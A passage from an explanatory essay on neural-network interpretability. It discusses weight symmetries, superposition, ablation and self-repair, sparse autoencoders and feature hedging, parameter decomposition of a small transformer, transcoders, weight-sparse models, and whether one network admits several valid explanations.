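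MCML says the regional plots make explanations trustworthy again, which is reasonable for interactions but too strong for correlated features. In the linear house model, another room changes the prediction by −0.316 for every house, so GADGET would keep the whole dataset as one region, and the weight on rooms would still describe only surplus rooms.

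## Can single weights, neurons or attention heads serve as the parts of a neural network?

A neural network computes its output in steps called layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, and the last layer produces the output. A neuron is one position in such a list. It multiplies each value from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant, and usually applies a nonlinear function to the sum. A common nonlinear function, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

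Most language models are transformers, which have attention heads as well as weights and neurons. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a list of numbers. Each layer adds to the numbers in this list. Its attention heads calculate how relevant earlier tokens are to the current one and bring in information from them. Then a small network of neurons, the MLP, processes each token's list separately. The model uses the final list to calculate a score, or logit, for every token that could come next.

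Weights, neurons and attention heads are easy to identify in the code, but it may not be possible to explain them one at a time.

### The same function with different weights

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and no nonlinear function, which outputs x₁ + x₂. One way to build it is

h₁ = x₁, h₂ = x₂, output = 1 × h₁ + 1 × h₂

Rotating the hidden layer by 45 degrees gives

h₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2, h₂ = (x₂ − x₁)/√2, output = √2 × h₁ + 0 × h₂

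The output weights have changed from (1, 1) to (√2, 0), but the output is the same for every input. Both hidden neurons matter in the first network, but we could delete h₂ from the second without changing its output. In their survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) explain that any invertible change of the hidden values works as long as the next layer's weights undo it, so the two output weights here can take any values except (0, 0). More data can't show which weights are right, because all these networks give the same output for every possible input.

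Nonlinear functions remove most of this freedom. If we apply ReLU to both hidden neurons, the first network outputs 1 for the inputs 1 and −1, while the rotated one outputs 0. We can still double every weight into a ReLU neuron, along with its constant, which doubles its output, and then halve the weights out of it to restore the original function. This lets us change the sizes of a ReLU neuron's weights, but we can't change their signs. With tanh, an S-shaped function for which tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), we can flip the signs of all the weights into and out of a neuron, but we can't rescale them.

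We can also reorder the neurons in a layer without changing what the network computes, and *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that this works with any activation function. Ten neurons can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, but this doesn't hinder interpretation because only the neurons' positions change. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) proves that when the layers are wide enough, a non-negligible share of weight settings can be changed only by reordering and rescaling if the network is to compute the same function. The proof does not show whether a particular trained network has one of these settings.

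An attention head's weights can change in more ways without changing what the head does. A head scores an earlier token's relevance by multiplying a query from the current token by a key from the earlier one. If the query and key were single numbers, a query weight of 2 and a key weight of 3 would give the same scores as weights of 1 and 6. According to *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024), two matrix products characterise each head in practice. One determines the relevance scores, and the other what the head adds to the current token's list. The separate matrices multiplied to form each product are partly arbitrary.

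Some models restrict this freedom by rotating queries and keys according to the tokens' positions. *GaugeQuant* (2026) shows that this leaves only a small set of possible rotations for queries and keys, while the other product keeps its full rotational freedom. The method uses this freedom to find coordinates in which a model's weights are easier to store at low precision.

A single weight thus fails the test of separate meaning even before we consider the data. Neurons do better, at least where a nonlinear function acts on each of them separately. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call such a set of coordinates a privileged basis. The neurons in a transformer's MLP have one, so it is at least sensible to ask what a particular neuron means. The running list of numbers that the transformer's layers add to has no privileged basis, so there is little reason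 to expect any particular number in it to mean anything.

### More concepts than neurons

A neuron often has no single meaning. Elhage and colleagues report that neurons in language models seem to rarely correspond cleanly to one property of the input, and that many respond to several unrelated properties. (These properties are usually called features, but "concepts" avoids confusion with a model's input variables.) They attribute this to superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction, or combination of neuron values, instead of its own neuron.

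"Toy Models of Superposition" describes a small network that compresses five features into two hidden numbers and then reconstructs all five. When the features were usually active, the network stored the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with directions arranged like the corners of a regular pentagon.

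Neighbouring corners of a pentagon are 72 degrees apart. If one feature has the value 1 and the others are 0, projecting the hidden values onto a neighbour's direction gives cos 72°, or 0.31, when it should give 0. The network can filter this out by giving each direction a squared length of 1.447 and subtracting 0.447 before applying ReLU. It then recovers exactly 1 for the active feature and 0 for the other four.

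The filter fails when features are active together. Suppose two features that are not neighbours both have the value 1. The same calculation gives 0 for both of them and 0.447 for the inactive feature between them. If features are rarely active, such errors are rare enough that the extra capacity outweighs them. But each hidden number responds to at least four of the five features, so no single feature describes what it represents.

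Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it was very unclear how far their results generalise to real networks. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026, first published in 2024) describes how the toy models led to efforts to recover the hidden directions from real language models.

The 2022 study mostly treated overlap between these directions as noise that a network must keep small. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) shows that overlap can be useful when features are correlated. In the house data, suppose we store only one number, (size + rooms)/√2, and estimate rooms as half of size plus half of rooms. If size and rooms were uncorrelated, the half that comes from size would be noise, and the R² would be 0.5. With their correlation of 0.90, the R² is 0.95.

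Prieto and colleagues tested this on text. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appear in each of 1.6 million passages and trained a network to compress and reconstruct these records. With only 200 hidden numbers, words with related meanings clustered together. The clusters weakened with 800 hidden numbers but came back when they penalised large weights. The twelve months formed a circle, and the direction for "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas".

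Other researchers had already found such clusters and circles in real language models. If the explanation also applies to those models, a concept's direction depends partly on which other concepts it tends to appear with, much as a weight in a linear model depends on the other features.

### When removing a part changes nothing

Researchers can also try to find out what a part does by ablating it, which means removing it or replacing its output, and seeing what changes. A simple case shows how this can mislead. Suppose two parts, a and b, each have the value 1, and the network outputs

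min(1, a + b)

Suppose a network has two parts, a and b, and its output is 1. The output stays at 1 if we remove either part, but drops to 0 if we remove both. Someone who tested the parts one at a time would conclude that neither matters. If the output were a × b instead, removing either part would reduce it to 0, so each would seem responsible for the whole output.

Shapley values give a and b half the credit each in the first case. They would do the same if a and b were each 0.5, even though removing either would then halve the output. So equal shares don't distinguish redundant parts from parts that each supply some of the output.

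When we remove a or b from min(1, a + b), the other does the same thing as before, but when we remove part of a language model, the remaining parts may change what they do. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023) by giving a 7-billion-parameter model 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner plays.

McGrath and colleagues compared two measures of a layer's importance. The first is its direct effect, meaning its own contribution to a logit. The final list of numbers is the sum of what all the layers added, so researchers can calculate each layer's contribution separately, roughly as they would read one term of a linear model. The second is its total effect, which McGrath and colleagues measured by replacing the layer's output with its output on other prompts and letting all the later layers respond.

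For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because later layers also lose information they might need. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made layer 20 contribute much more to the correct answer. Some late MLP layers normally lower the logit of the leading answer, and they lowered it less when an earlier layer no longer supported that answer. For ablations in the middle of the model, these changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit.

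A study of the smaller model GPT-2 Small had already found attention heads that act as backups, and suggested dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, as a possible cause. But the model in *The Hydra Effect* was trained without dropout, so there must be at least one other cause.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated individual heads on ordinary training text instead of factual prompts. They define self-repair as the head's lost direct effect minus the resulting drop in the final logit. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and replacing its output lowers that logit by 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

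Self-repair occurred in models of several sizes and families, especially in later layers, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the ablated head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. Multiplying every ablation score by a fixed factor, such as three, would therefore not correct for self-repair.

Some of the repair needs no backup part. Before calculating the logits, the model divides the final list by a number that grows with the size of the values in it. Removing a head often makes these values smaller, so the model divides by less and all the remaining contributions grow. Suppose a token has a logit of 10, of which one head supplies 0.5. If removing the head lowers the divisor so that everything else grows by 2%, the logit becomes 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69. The loss is 0.31 instead of 0.5. According to Rushing and Nanda,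 this effect may account for 30% of self-repair.

The effect also depends on how the head is ablated. One test covered the 2% of tokens where a particular head in a small model contributed most. Replacing the head's output with its output on other text lowered the divisor for 91% of these tokens, and setting the output to zero lowered it for all of them.

A small ablation effect is therefore weak evidence that a part is idle. Ablating parts in combination would reveal backups, but 32 heads have more than four billion combinations. McGrath and colleagues also ask whether the layer that produced an answer is responsible for it, or the layers that would have taken over. A head may also be the wrong unit. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) divide a network's weights into parameter components instead and find that the computations in attention layers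 typically span several heads.

### Learning a dictionary of directions

If concepts correspond to directions, an obvious next step is to find those directions and use them as the parts. Sparse autoencoders are a popular tool for this. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild another network's internal activity from a few items in a dictionary:

activity ≈ constant + sum of (activation × direction)

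Each item, called a latent, has its own direction. For any token, most latents have an activation of zero. When a language model reads "Canada", for example, we might hope to find active latents for "country", "North America" and "starts with C".

Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction while keeping the number of active latents small. The dictionary can have more latents than the layer has neurons, so in principle it can undo superposition. But this objective doesn't require each latent to match a single concept, and when concepts are correlated, a latent that mixes them can give a lower error.

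Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, showed this in the smallest possible case. They trained an autoencoder with only one latent on artificial activity created from two concepts, A and B, with perpendicular directions. Ideally the latent would represent A, the more common concept, and ignore B.

This is the same problem as leaving rooms out of the house model. If the latent switches on exactly when A is present, its direction must include the amount of B that A predicts in order to minimise the squared error. That amount is the probability of B when A is present minus its probability when A is absent.

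| Relation | B when A is present | B when A is absent | Best amount of B in the latent | Result of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | Latent for A alone |
| B occurs only with A | 0.2 | 0 | +0.2 | Some B mixed in |
| Positive correlation | 0.2 | 0.1 | +0.1 | Some B mixed in, unless the penalty on activations is strong |
| Negative correlation | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | Some B subtracted |

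In the second row, mixing lowers the average error. When A is present, a latent for A alone misses B 20% of the time, which gives an average squared error of 0.2. A latent for "A plus 0.2 of B" always has some error, but its average squared error is lower, at 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. Chanin and colleagues call this feature hedging. A stronger penalty on activations doesn't help in the second and fourth rows, because mixing doesn't make the latent active more often. Adding a second latent solved the problem for both kinds of correlation, because B then had its own direction.

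Nobody knows a language model's true concepts, so Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging indirectly. They trained autoencoders on two small language models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, then added 64 new latents to each autoencoder and continued training. Old latents that had contained parts of the new concepts should have lost those parts, while pure ones should have stayed the same. To allow for chance, they subtracted the change expected along 64 random directions.

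The old latents did change. They changed much more in small dictionaries, particularly those with 4,096 latents or fewer, but they still changed in dictionaries with 65,536. In one case, a new latent responded to code that loads style sheets into web pages. The old latent that lost most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an attribute that web pages mainly use to link style sheets. The latents are unstable in the same way as a weight in a linear model, which changes when someone adds a correlated feature.

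A bigger dictionary reduces hedging but worsens a problem called absorption. When a general concept and a specific one both have latents, the autoencoder can use fewer latents by activating only the specific one. A latent that seems to represent US cities may then fail to respond to New York or Detroit, because those cities have their own latents. The general latent's meaning therefore depends on which other latents are in the dictionary.

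### Too few active latents

A dictionary with enough latents can still mix concepts if too few latents may be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) created activity from five concepts, each present 40% of the time, so that two were present on average. One concept was positively correlated with the other four. An autoencoder that could use two latents on average learned all five concepts correctly. When the limit was lowered to 1.8, the latents for the other four concepts each picked up some of the first concept. With negative correlations, they picked up a negative amount of it. Training moved these autoencoders away from the correct dictionary, which they had started with.

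In a larger test with 50 concepts, 11 were present on average. With a limit of five active latents, the trained dictionary had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary. Researchers commonly compare autoencoders by how well they reconstruct activity at a given number of active latents, so they would reject the true dictionary.

With a limit of 18, the autoencoder also mixed concepts but learned many of them correctly, whereas a limit that was too low affected every latent. Starting with too many active latents and gradually reducing the number to 11 also gave the correct dictionary, but starting with too few and increasing the number did not fully work.

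For real language models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a check that doesn't require knowing the true concepts. If latents share mixed-in concepts, their directions overlap more, so the average overlap between pairs of latents should be lowest near the right limit. In the 50-concept test, it was lowest at exactly 11. On Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, the overlap rose sharply when the number of active latents fell below about 200. Autoencoders near this point also did best when a classifier had to recognise known concepts from a few latents. Many publicly available autoencoders use fewer than 100 active latents, which suggests mixing is common in them.

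The check is more useful for ruling out bad limits than for finding the best one, because the overlap sometimes stays low over a wide range of limits. There may be no single best limit. In Gemma-2-2b, some latents seemed purer with 750 active latents than with 200, while others seemed more mixed, so the limit may have been too low for some and too high for others.

Chanin and colleagues tried to make hedging and absorption cancel out. They started from matryoshka autoencoders, which also require the first few latents to reconstruct the activity without the rest. This reduces absorption but increases hedging, because those few latents form a very small dictionary. They therefore gave the error of these smaller dictionaries less weight in training. In a toy case with one general concept and three equally common specific ones, a weight of 0.25 produced nearly pure latents. When the specific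 concepts had different frequencies, no single weight worked for all three. On Gemma-2-2b, weighting each smaller dictionary's error 0.75 times as much as that of the next larger one improved several benchmark scores over both the ordinary and the matryoshka versions. One measure of how well latents separate concepts was better at higher weights, and the researchers could not fully explain why.

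## Can a network's weights be divided into parts that work on their own?

Sparse autoencoders divide up a network's activity, which is the result of its computation. Because the weights perform that computation, some researchers try to divide the weights instead, an approach called parameter decomposition. They look for sets of weight values, called parameter components, that add up to the network's full weights. For each input, it should be possible to remove all but a few components without changing the output. Such a component would be a part that works on its own, even if its weights were spread over many neurons and attention heads.

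### Splitting a matrix into pieces

A layer's weights form a matrix W, a table with one row for each number the layer produces and one column for each number it receives. Recent versions of parameter decomposition write each matrix as a sum of pieces:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each u and each v is a list of numbers, and uvᵀ is the table of all products of an entry of u with an entry of v, called a rank-one matrix. Given an input x, a piece multiplies the matching entries of v and x and adds the results to get one number, v · x. Its output is u times that number. The piece therefore responds only to the part of x that lies along v, and its output always lies along u. When v · x is zero, the output is zero.

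There are infinitely many ways to split a matrix like this. For example, a matrix that passes on two numbers, x₁ and x₂, unchanged can be split into one piece that passes on x₁ and another that passes on x₂. It can also be split into one piece that writes the average of the two numbers in both positions and another that adds half their difference, (x₁ − x₂)/2, to the first position and subtracts it from the second. Both splits give the same result for every input, just as the house model gives the same result whether it uses size and rooms or their sum and difference.

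Parameter decomposition selects the split that needs the fewest pieces per input, so the choice between these two can depend on the inputs. If x₁ and x₂ are rarely nonzero together, the first split usually needs only one piece per input and the second needs both. If x₁ and x₂ are nearly always equal, the second split needs only one piece. Parameter decomposition also allows more pieces than a matrix has rows or columns, because a network in superposition may carry out more computations than it has neurons.

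### Learning which pieces matter

The first version, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, appeared in early 2025. Each component was a full set of weights for the network, so a hundred components took a hundred times as much memory as the network. For each input, the method estimated each component's importance using gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes. It then kept the k most important components and trained them to reproduce the network's output.

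Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) list several problems with this method in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. Its results depended heavily on k, and nobody knows the right k for a real network in advance. Gradients are also often bad at predicting the effect of removing a component.

Their own method uses rank-one pieces, which researchers can later group into full components. Small networks learn to predict each piece's causal importance, g, for each input, on a scale from 0 to 1. During training, the method multiplies each piece by

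g + (1 − g) × r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 always stays intact, while a piece with an importance of 0 may stay, shrink or disappear. Training rewards outputs that match the original network's and penalises high importances. The importance of a piece should therefore stay high only on inputs where losing the piece would spoil the output.

This method found the known mechanisms in all the toy networks used to test the first version, and in two harder ones.

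### Why any combination must be removable

Suppose piece A raises a logit by 3 and piece B lowers the same logit by 3. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that removes all the supposedly unimportant pieces at once would let both pass as unimportant. But removing only one of them changes the logit by 3. Parameter decomposition therefore uses a stricter test, in which removing any combination of the supposedly unimportant pieces, wholly or partly, must leave the output the same. Under this test, A and B both count as important.

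Bushnaq and colleagues show that a decomposition can be meaningless if pieces that cancel out are ignored. Suppose a network has a single weight of 3, so that it outputs 3x, and there are 1,000 training inputs. One possible decomposition gives every input its own component with a weight of 3, and adds one more component with a weight of −2,997 that never counts as important. The components add up to 3, as they should, and each input needs only one of them to get the right output. But this decomposition is just a list of the training inputs. It fails the stricter test, because leaving in a second input's component doubles the output to 6x.

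The stricter test also allows researchers to combine explanations. Suppose one set of pieces is enough to explain the output for one input, and another set is enough for a second input. If the unimportant pieces make no difference, the two sets together must work for both inputs. Researchers could then start with single prompts and build up an account of the whole model.

Nobody can check every combination of pieces to keep or remove, because with 10,000 pieces the number of combinations has about 3,000 digits. The 2025 method tries combinations at random, which worked for toy networks but not for language models. When training used only random removals, a deliberate search could still find combinations that made the output worse than random.

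The 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition, includes this search in training. An optimiser looks for the removals of unimportant pieces that do the most damage, and training then adjusts the pieces and their importances to reduce that damage. The method also penalises pieces that matter on many inputs, to discourage pieces that combine several unrelated roles. But some pieces still seemed to have two unrelated roles, depending on whether v · x was positive or negative.

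### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters. They divided 24 of its weight matrices into 38,912 pieces, leaving out those that translate between tokens and lists of numbers. After training, 9,972 pieces were still in use, and on average 205 had an importance above zero at each token position.

They then measured how well the model predicts text using only some of the pieces. The loss in the table is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave the correct next token. The last column shows how much of its original training the model had needed to reach the same loss.

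| Pieces used | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant pieces shrunk at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Every piece multiplied by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

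Even with all the pieces, the loss is slightly higher than the original network's, because the pieces add up to the original weights only when a small leftover matrix is included.

With only the 205 or so important pieces at each position, the typical probability of the correct token (the geometric mean) falls from 6.7% to 5.3%. The model had already reached 5.3% after about an eighth of its training, so the short explanation leaves out most of what it learned in the other seven eighths.

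Few other studies report compute recovered. In one that did, replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with a 16-million-latent sparse autoencoder recovered 10%. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced nearly the whole model and recovered 8–27%, but their model was much smaller, and the comparison assumes that training used compute about equally efficiently for both models.

### When an adversary chooses the removals

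The results are much worse when an optimiser chooses which pieces to remove. The optimiser could remove only unimportant pieces and had to remove the same ones for every text in a batch. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the damage by KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every token the same probability and grows as their predictions diverge.

| Search steps | KL divergence from the original model |
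|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the damaged model is much worse than this uniform model. Many of the pieces labelled unimportant therefore matter in some combinations.

But a decomposition can fail this test for reasons that have little to do with how the model normally works. Suppose 10,000 inactive pieces each raise or lower a logit by 0.01, at random. Together, they typically change the logit by about 1. If an adversary removes all the pieces that lower it, the remaining 5,000 or so raise it by about 50. Bushnaq and colleagues would still like to call such pieces inactive, since their effects normally cancel out.

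This argument fits poorly with the stricter test, which was meant to rule out this kind of cancellation. The two cases differ in degree, since A and B in the earlier example cancel large, systematic effects, while these pieces cancel many tiny, unrelated ones. Bushnaq and colleagues admit that they have no fully satisfying way to decide how much robustness is enough. They suggest that a decomposition should at least withstand the removals that researchers are likely to make in practice. That seems reasonable for someone who plans to edit a model, but it doesn't guarantee that explanations of single prompts will combine into an explanation of the whole model.

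The number of pieces a prediction needs depends heavily on the test. Bushnaq and colleagues found 14 pieces that were enough for the model to predict the closing angle bracket after "< u , v" when all the others were removed. But the prediction failed completely when an adversary chose which of the other pieces to leave in. Under this stricter test, even a shorter version of the prompt needed 162 pieces.

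### How the pieces interact

Many pieces have recognisable roles. One in the second layer responds to words such as "and", "or" and "but", and another to newlines. In attention, though, the effect of a query piece depends on which key pieces it meets. The relevance score is a sum with one term for each pair of pieces:

(number read by the query piece) × (match between the pieces) × (number read by the key piece)

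For example, one query piece responds to forms of "to be" and similar verbs, and one key piece responds to "it". Together they detect phrases like "it is", which neither could detect alone, so this is an interaction, like the garden premium.

A single piece can also span several heads. One head in the second layer mostly attends to the previous token, but other heads do this too. Bushnaq and colleagues traced much of this behaviour to one query piece and one key piece, both with sizeable weights in several heads. The query piece is important on 96.7% of tokens and the key piece on 99.8%. Removing the query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing most other query pieces made little difference. For this behaviour, the pair of pieces seems a better unit of explanation than a head.

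In the MLP layers, pieces of the weights can interact through the neurons' nonlinear functions. Suppose one piece contributes 2 to a ReLU neuron's input and another contributes −1. Together they make the neuron output 1, but separately they would make it output 2 and 0, which add up to 2. So even when the pieces add up exactly to the network's weights, their separate outputs may not add up to the network's output.

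Bushnaq and colleagues argue that such interactions may still be manageable. If a network uses the same MLP layer to recall where the Eiffel Tower is and to do arithmetic with months, it will make mistakes unless the two computations interfere little with each other. They checked this by measuring how strongly pairs of pieces connect to the same neurons and how often both pieces are strongly active at the same time. Most pairs scored low. Many of the high-scoring pairs belonged to the same larger component or included one of a few pieces that interacted with nearly everything. The second layer had especially many interactions, perhaps because the method had not decomposed it well.

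They call this measure crude, partly because it doesn't show whether an interaction affects the output. They can also trace how strongly one piece influences another, but they can't yet calculate the model's output from a diagram of these influences.

The pieces sometimes look more separate when their effects are measured on a different scale. In the bracket example, the model gave the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing one MLP piece lowered this to 0.158, removing another lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. The separate drops add up to 0.693, but the joint drop is only 0.501. In log-odds, the separate drops are 1.86 and 1.32, which add up to 3.18, close to the joint drop of 3.22. This is only one prompt, but anyone who measures interactions between pieces has to choose a scale first, as with logistic regression.

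### Comparison with transcoders

A transcoder is a separate network trained to imitate a model's MLP layer with a few active latents at a time. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers with transcoders trained in the usual way, to match each layer's output. At the same number of active parts, the model predicted text worse than with parameter decomposition, for all three ways they counted the parts.

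The comparison was not quite fair, because parameter decomposition trains on the model's final output. When the transcoders did the same, the best of them raised the loss by only 0.18, compared with 0.32–0.42 for the decomposition. However, these transcoders worked well only under the conditions they were trained in. Those trained on the original model's activity raised the loss by 2.9–3.5 when they instead received the output of other transcoders. Those trained on the output of other transcoders did poorly when they received the original model's activity. They had apparently learned to compensate for each other's errors, so one could not explain a transcoder without the others. Parameter decomposition did about equally well in all these conditions.

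Larger transcoders also tend to split one latent into several narrower ones. When Bushnaq and colleagues gave their method between half and four times the usual number of pieces, it always used about 6,500–7,000, while the transcoders used nearly all the latents available. This is good evidence that the number of pieces the method uses reflects something about the model.

A second, less convincing test measured the share of parts that had more than one close match in a larger decomposition. It was 57% for one kind of transcoder and 2.7% for parameter decomposition. A match required a similarity above 0.5, but when Bushnaq and colleagues ran their method twice with different random seeds, the best matches for the write directions had an average similarity of only 0.48. Many parts may therefore have lacked multiple matches simply because matches of any kind were rare.

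### Editing a model by hand

If a piece does only one job, changing it should change only that job. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a piece that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as a colon, but hardly responds to colons elsewhere. They replaced its write direction with one that makes the letter "o" more likely, so that the model would turn every emoticon into a surprised face.

The edit worked, but LoRA, a common method that trains a small addition to a weight matrix, often worked better. With 10 training examples, LoRA caused fewer unwanted changes than the edit in the surrounding text but more elsewhere. With 947 examples, LoRA did better on both measures. The researchers also acknowledge that they picked emoticons because the model seemed to have a few pieces devoted to them. The edit shows that they understood what this piece does, but not that most pieces are as easy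 to change.

### Decomposing only part of a model

In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) first tested the random-removal method on a tiny transformer with a known task. A special token appeared twice in each sequence, and the network had to predict the token that had followed it the first time. This takes two steps, one in each layer, and the decomposition recovered both, with a single piece in every query and key matrix. The matrix that carries the token's identity in the second layer needed 11 pieces, with about five in use at a time, probably because one number is not enough to tell 128 tokens apart.

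Next, they decomposed GPT-2 Small using only two sentences, one stating that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and the other that Tiger Woods plays golf. This gave 96 active pieces. In the first MLP layer, two pieces were specific to Bryant's name and one to Woods's. Suppressing them made the model much less likely to name the right sport, with little effect on unrelated facts. The model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for the most famous athlete in golf, so the edit removed the link in only one direction.

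Two sentences give little evidence of what a piece does on other text. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, address this by also training on ordinary text. A catch-all component handles everything that isn't needed for the chosen inputs. It stays fully on for ordinary text, but an adversary can remove any amount of it for the chosen inputs, so the pieces have to explain the network's behavior on those inputs without it.

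In one test, researchers extracted the pieces that the 67-million-parameter model uses for CSS, the language that styles web pages. This took about 7% of the compute of the full decomposition and gave 1,638 pieces. A model made of only these pieces had a KL divergence from the original of about 0.6 on CSS and at least 2 on every other language. On English text, it mostly predicted "the". So a subset of the weights could predict CSS fairly well on its own.

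Damaging only the model's CSS ability was harder, because many of the 1,638 pieces also matter for other text. Removing them all would damage much more than CSS, so Vigouroux and Sharkey had to search for pieces that are rarely active elsewhere, such as one that responds to indentation in CSS but not in Python. Removing these made the model worse at CSS without making it worse at other languages.

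Their strictest test used a 12-layer transformer and two common lines of Python, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". The decomposition found 248 pieces. Removing the pieces specific to one line erased that line's abbreviation, "np" or "pd", from the model's predictions and barely affected its predictions on other text. A simpler decomposition was trained on the two lines alone, and removing its pieces heavily damaged predictions on other text.

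Vigouroux and Sharkey then swapped the write directions of two pairs of pieces. The model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", while most predictions on other text barely changed. The swap is better evidence than a removal, because training never optimised the pieces to work after a swap. The researchers also chose both pairs in advance and tried no others. Still, they call short memorised phrases a relatively easy target and expect broader knowledge to be harder to edit.

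### Training a network with few weights

Another option is to train a network that is easier to take apart. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) forced most of a transformer's weights to be zero during training. Each neuron then has few connections, so there are fewer to trace.

Zero weights also remove some of the arbitrariness in a network's internal coordinates. The earlier network that outputs x₁ + x₂ through two hidden neurons has four nonzero weights when each neuron takes one input, and five if we rotate the hidden layer by 45 degrees. The sparsest version computes the sum in one neuron and has only three. We could read its structure directly from the connections, although its weights can still be rescaled without changing the output.

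Gao and colleagues looked for circuits, the smallest parts of a model that can still do a given task. On average across several simple tasks, circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model with a similar loss. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary for the tasks as well as sufficient. More accurate circuits needed more connections.

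*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests whether single weights can be explained. In a dense model, the same weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. In the sparse models, a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights had their own explanation, far more than in dense models. The study also counts zeros as trivially interpretable. This is fair, since a zero means that two neurons have no direct connection, but there are so many zeros that the total share of interpretable weights looks very high, so the share among nonzero weights is more informative.

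A sparse network, which must keep most of its weights at zero, can compute only some of the functions that a dense network of the same size can. The 2026 study reports only that its sparse models retain "some language modeling capability". The 16-fold difference is between models with similar losses, so it doesn't account for any extra size or training the sparse model needed to reach that loss.

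To also help people understand existing models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with linear maps, called bridges, that translate between their internal activity. Training requires the models to predict text well even when some layers come from one and some from the other. This ties the two together more closely than matching their final outputs would, but the sparse model could still compute a layer's result differently from the dense one.

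### Several explanations of one network

Even a complete search may not find a single right explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on simple logical functions so that they could list every candidate explanation. They found several circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour, and several interpretations of the same circuit. Several algorithms could also match a network's internal activity, and a single algorithm could match different parts of that activity.

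For example, a network can check whether exactly one of two switches is on by testing for "at least one, but not both" or for "the first without the second, or the second without the first", and the two tests always give the same answer. In the earlier network with the output min(1, a + b), either part is a sufficient circuit on its own. Unlike in the Rashomon effect, there is only one network here, and we already know all its weights.

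One reply is that stricter tests leave fewer explanations. The any-combination test rejects the list of training inputs and the 14-piece account of the bracket prediction, although both reproduce the right outputs. Méloux and colleagues likewise point to a framework that requires an explanation to pass several complementary tests. But stricter tests don't always leave just one explanation. In the min(1, a + b) network, if we label a important and b unimportant, the output stays at 1 however much of b we remove. The reverse labeling also passes the test, and neither shows that there is a backup. Vigouroux and Sharkey raise the same concern about redundant mechanisms in real models.

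Repeated runs also give mixed results. When Bushnaq and colleagues used different random seeds, each piece's best match in another run had an average similarity of 0.48 for write directions and 0.52 for read directions, where 1 is a perfect match. Untrained pieces scored about 0.13, so the runs found some of the same structure. Transcoders trained in the usual way were more consistent, at 0.81 for one kind and 0.61 for another. Vigouroux and Sharkey found strong agreement between two runs that decomposed only the two Python lines, especially for read directions. When they decomposed each line separately, 69 of the 77 pieces from the joint decomposition had a strong match in at least one of the separate ones.

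Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a network must have one correct decomposition. Networks may learn well partly because many different sets of weights give good solutions, and there may similarly be many ways to divide a network's weights that are equally faithful to its computation. They would rather have a faithful decomposition than one that comes out the same every time.

This reply is good if the different decompositions agree about what will happen when someone changes the network. The swap of "np" and "pd" worked whether or not another run would have found the same pieces. The reply is weaker as a defense of the claim that the model stores a fact in a particular piece, because another equally good decomposition might divide that fact between several pieces.

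## Are linear models still easier for people to understand?

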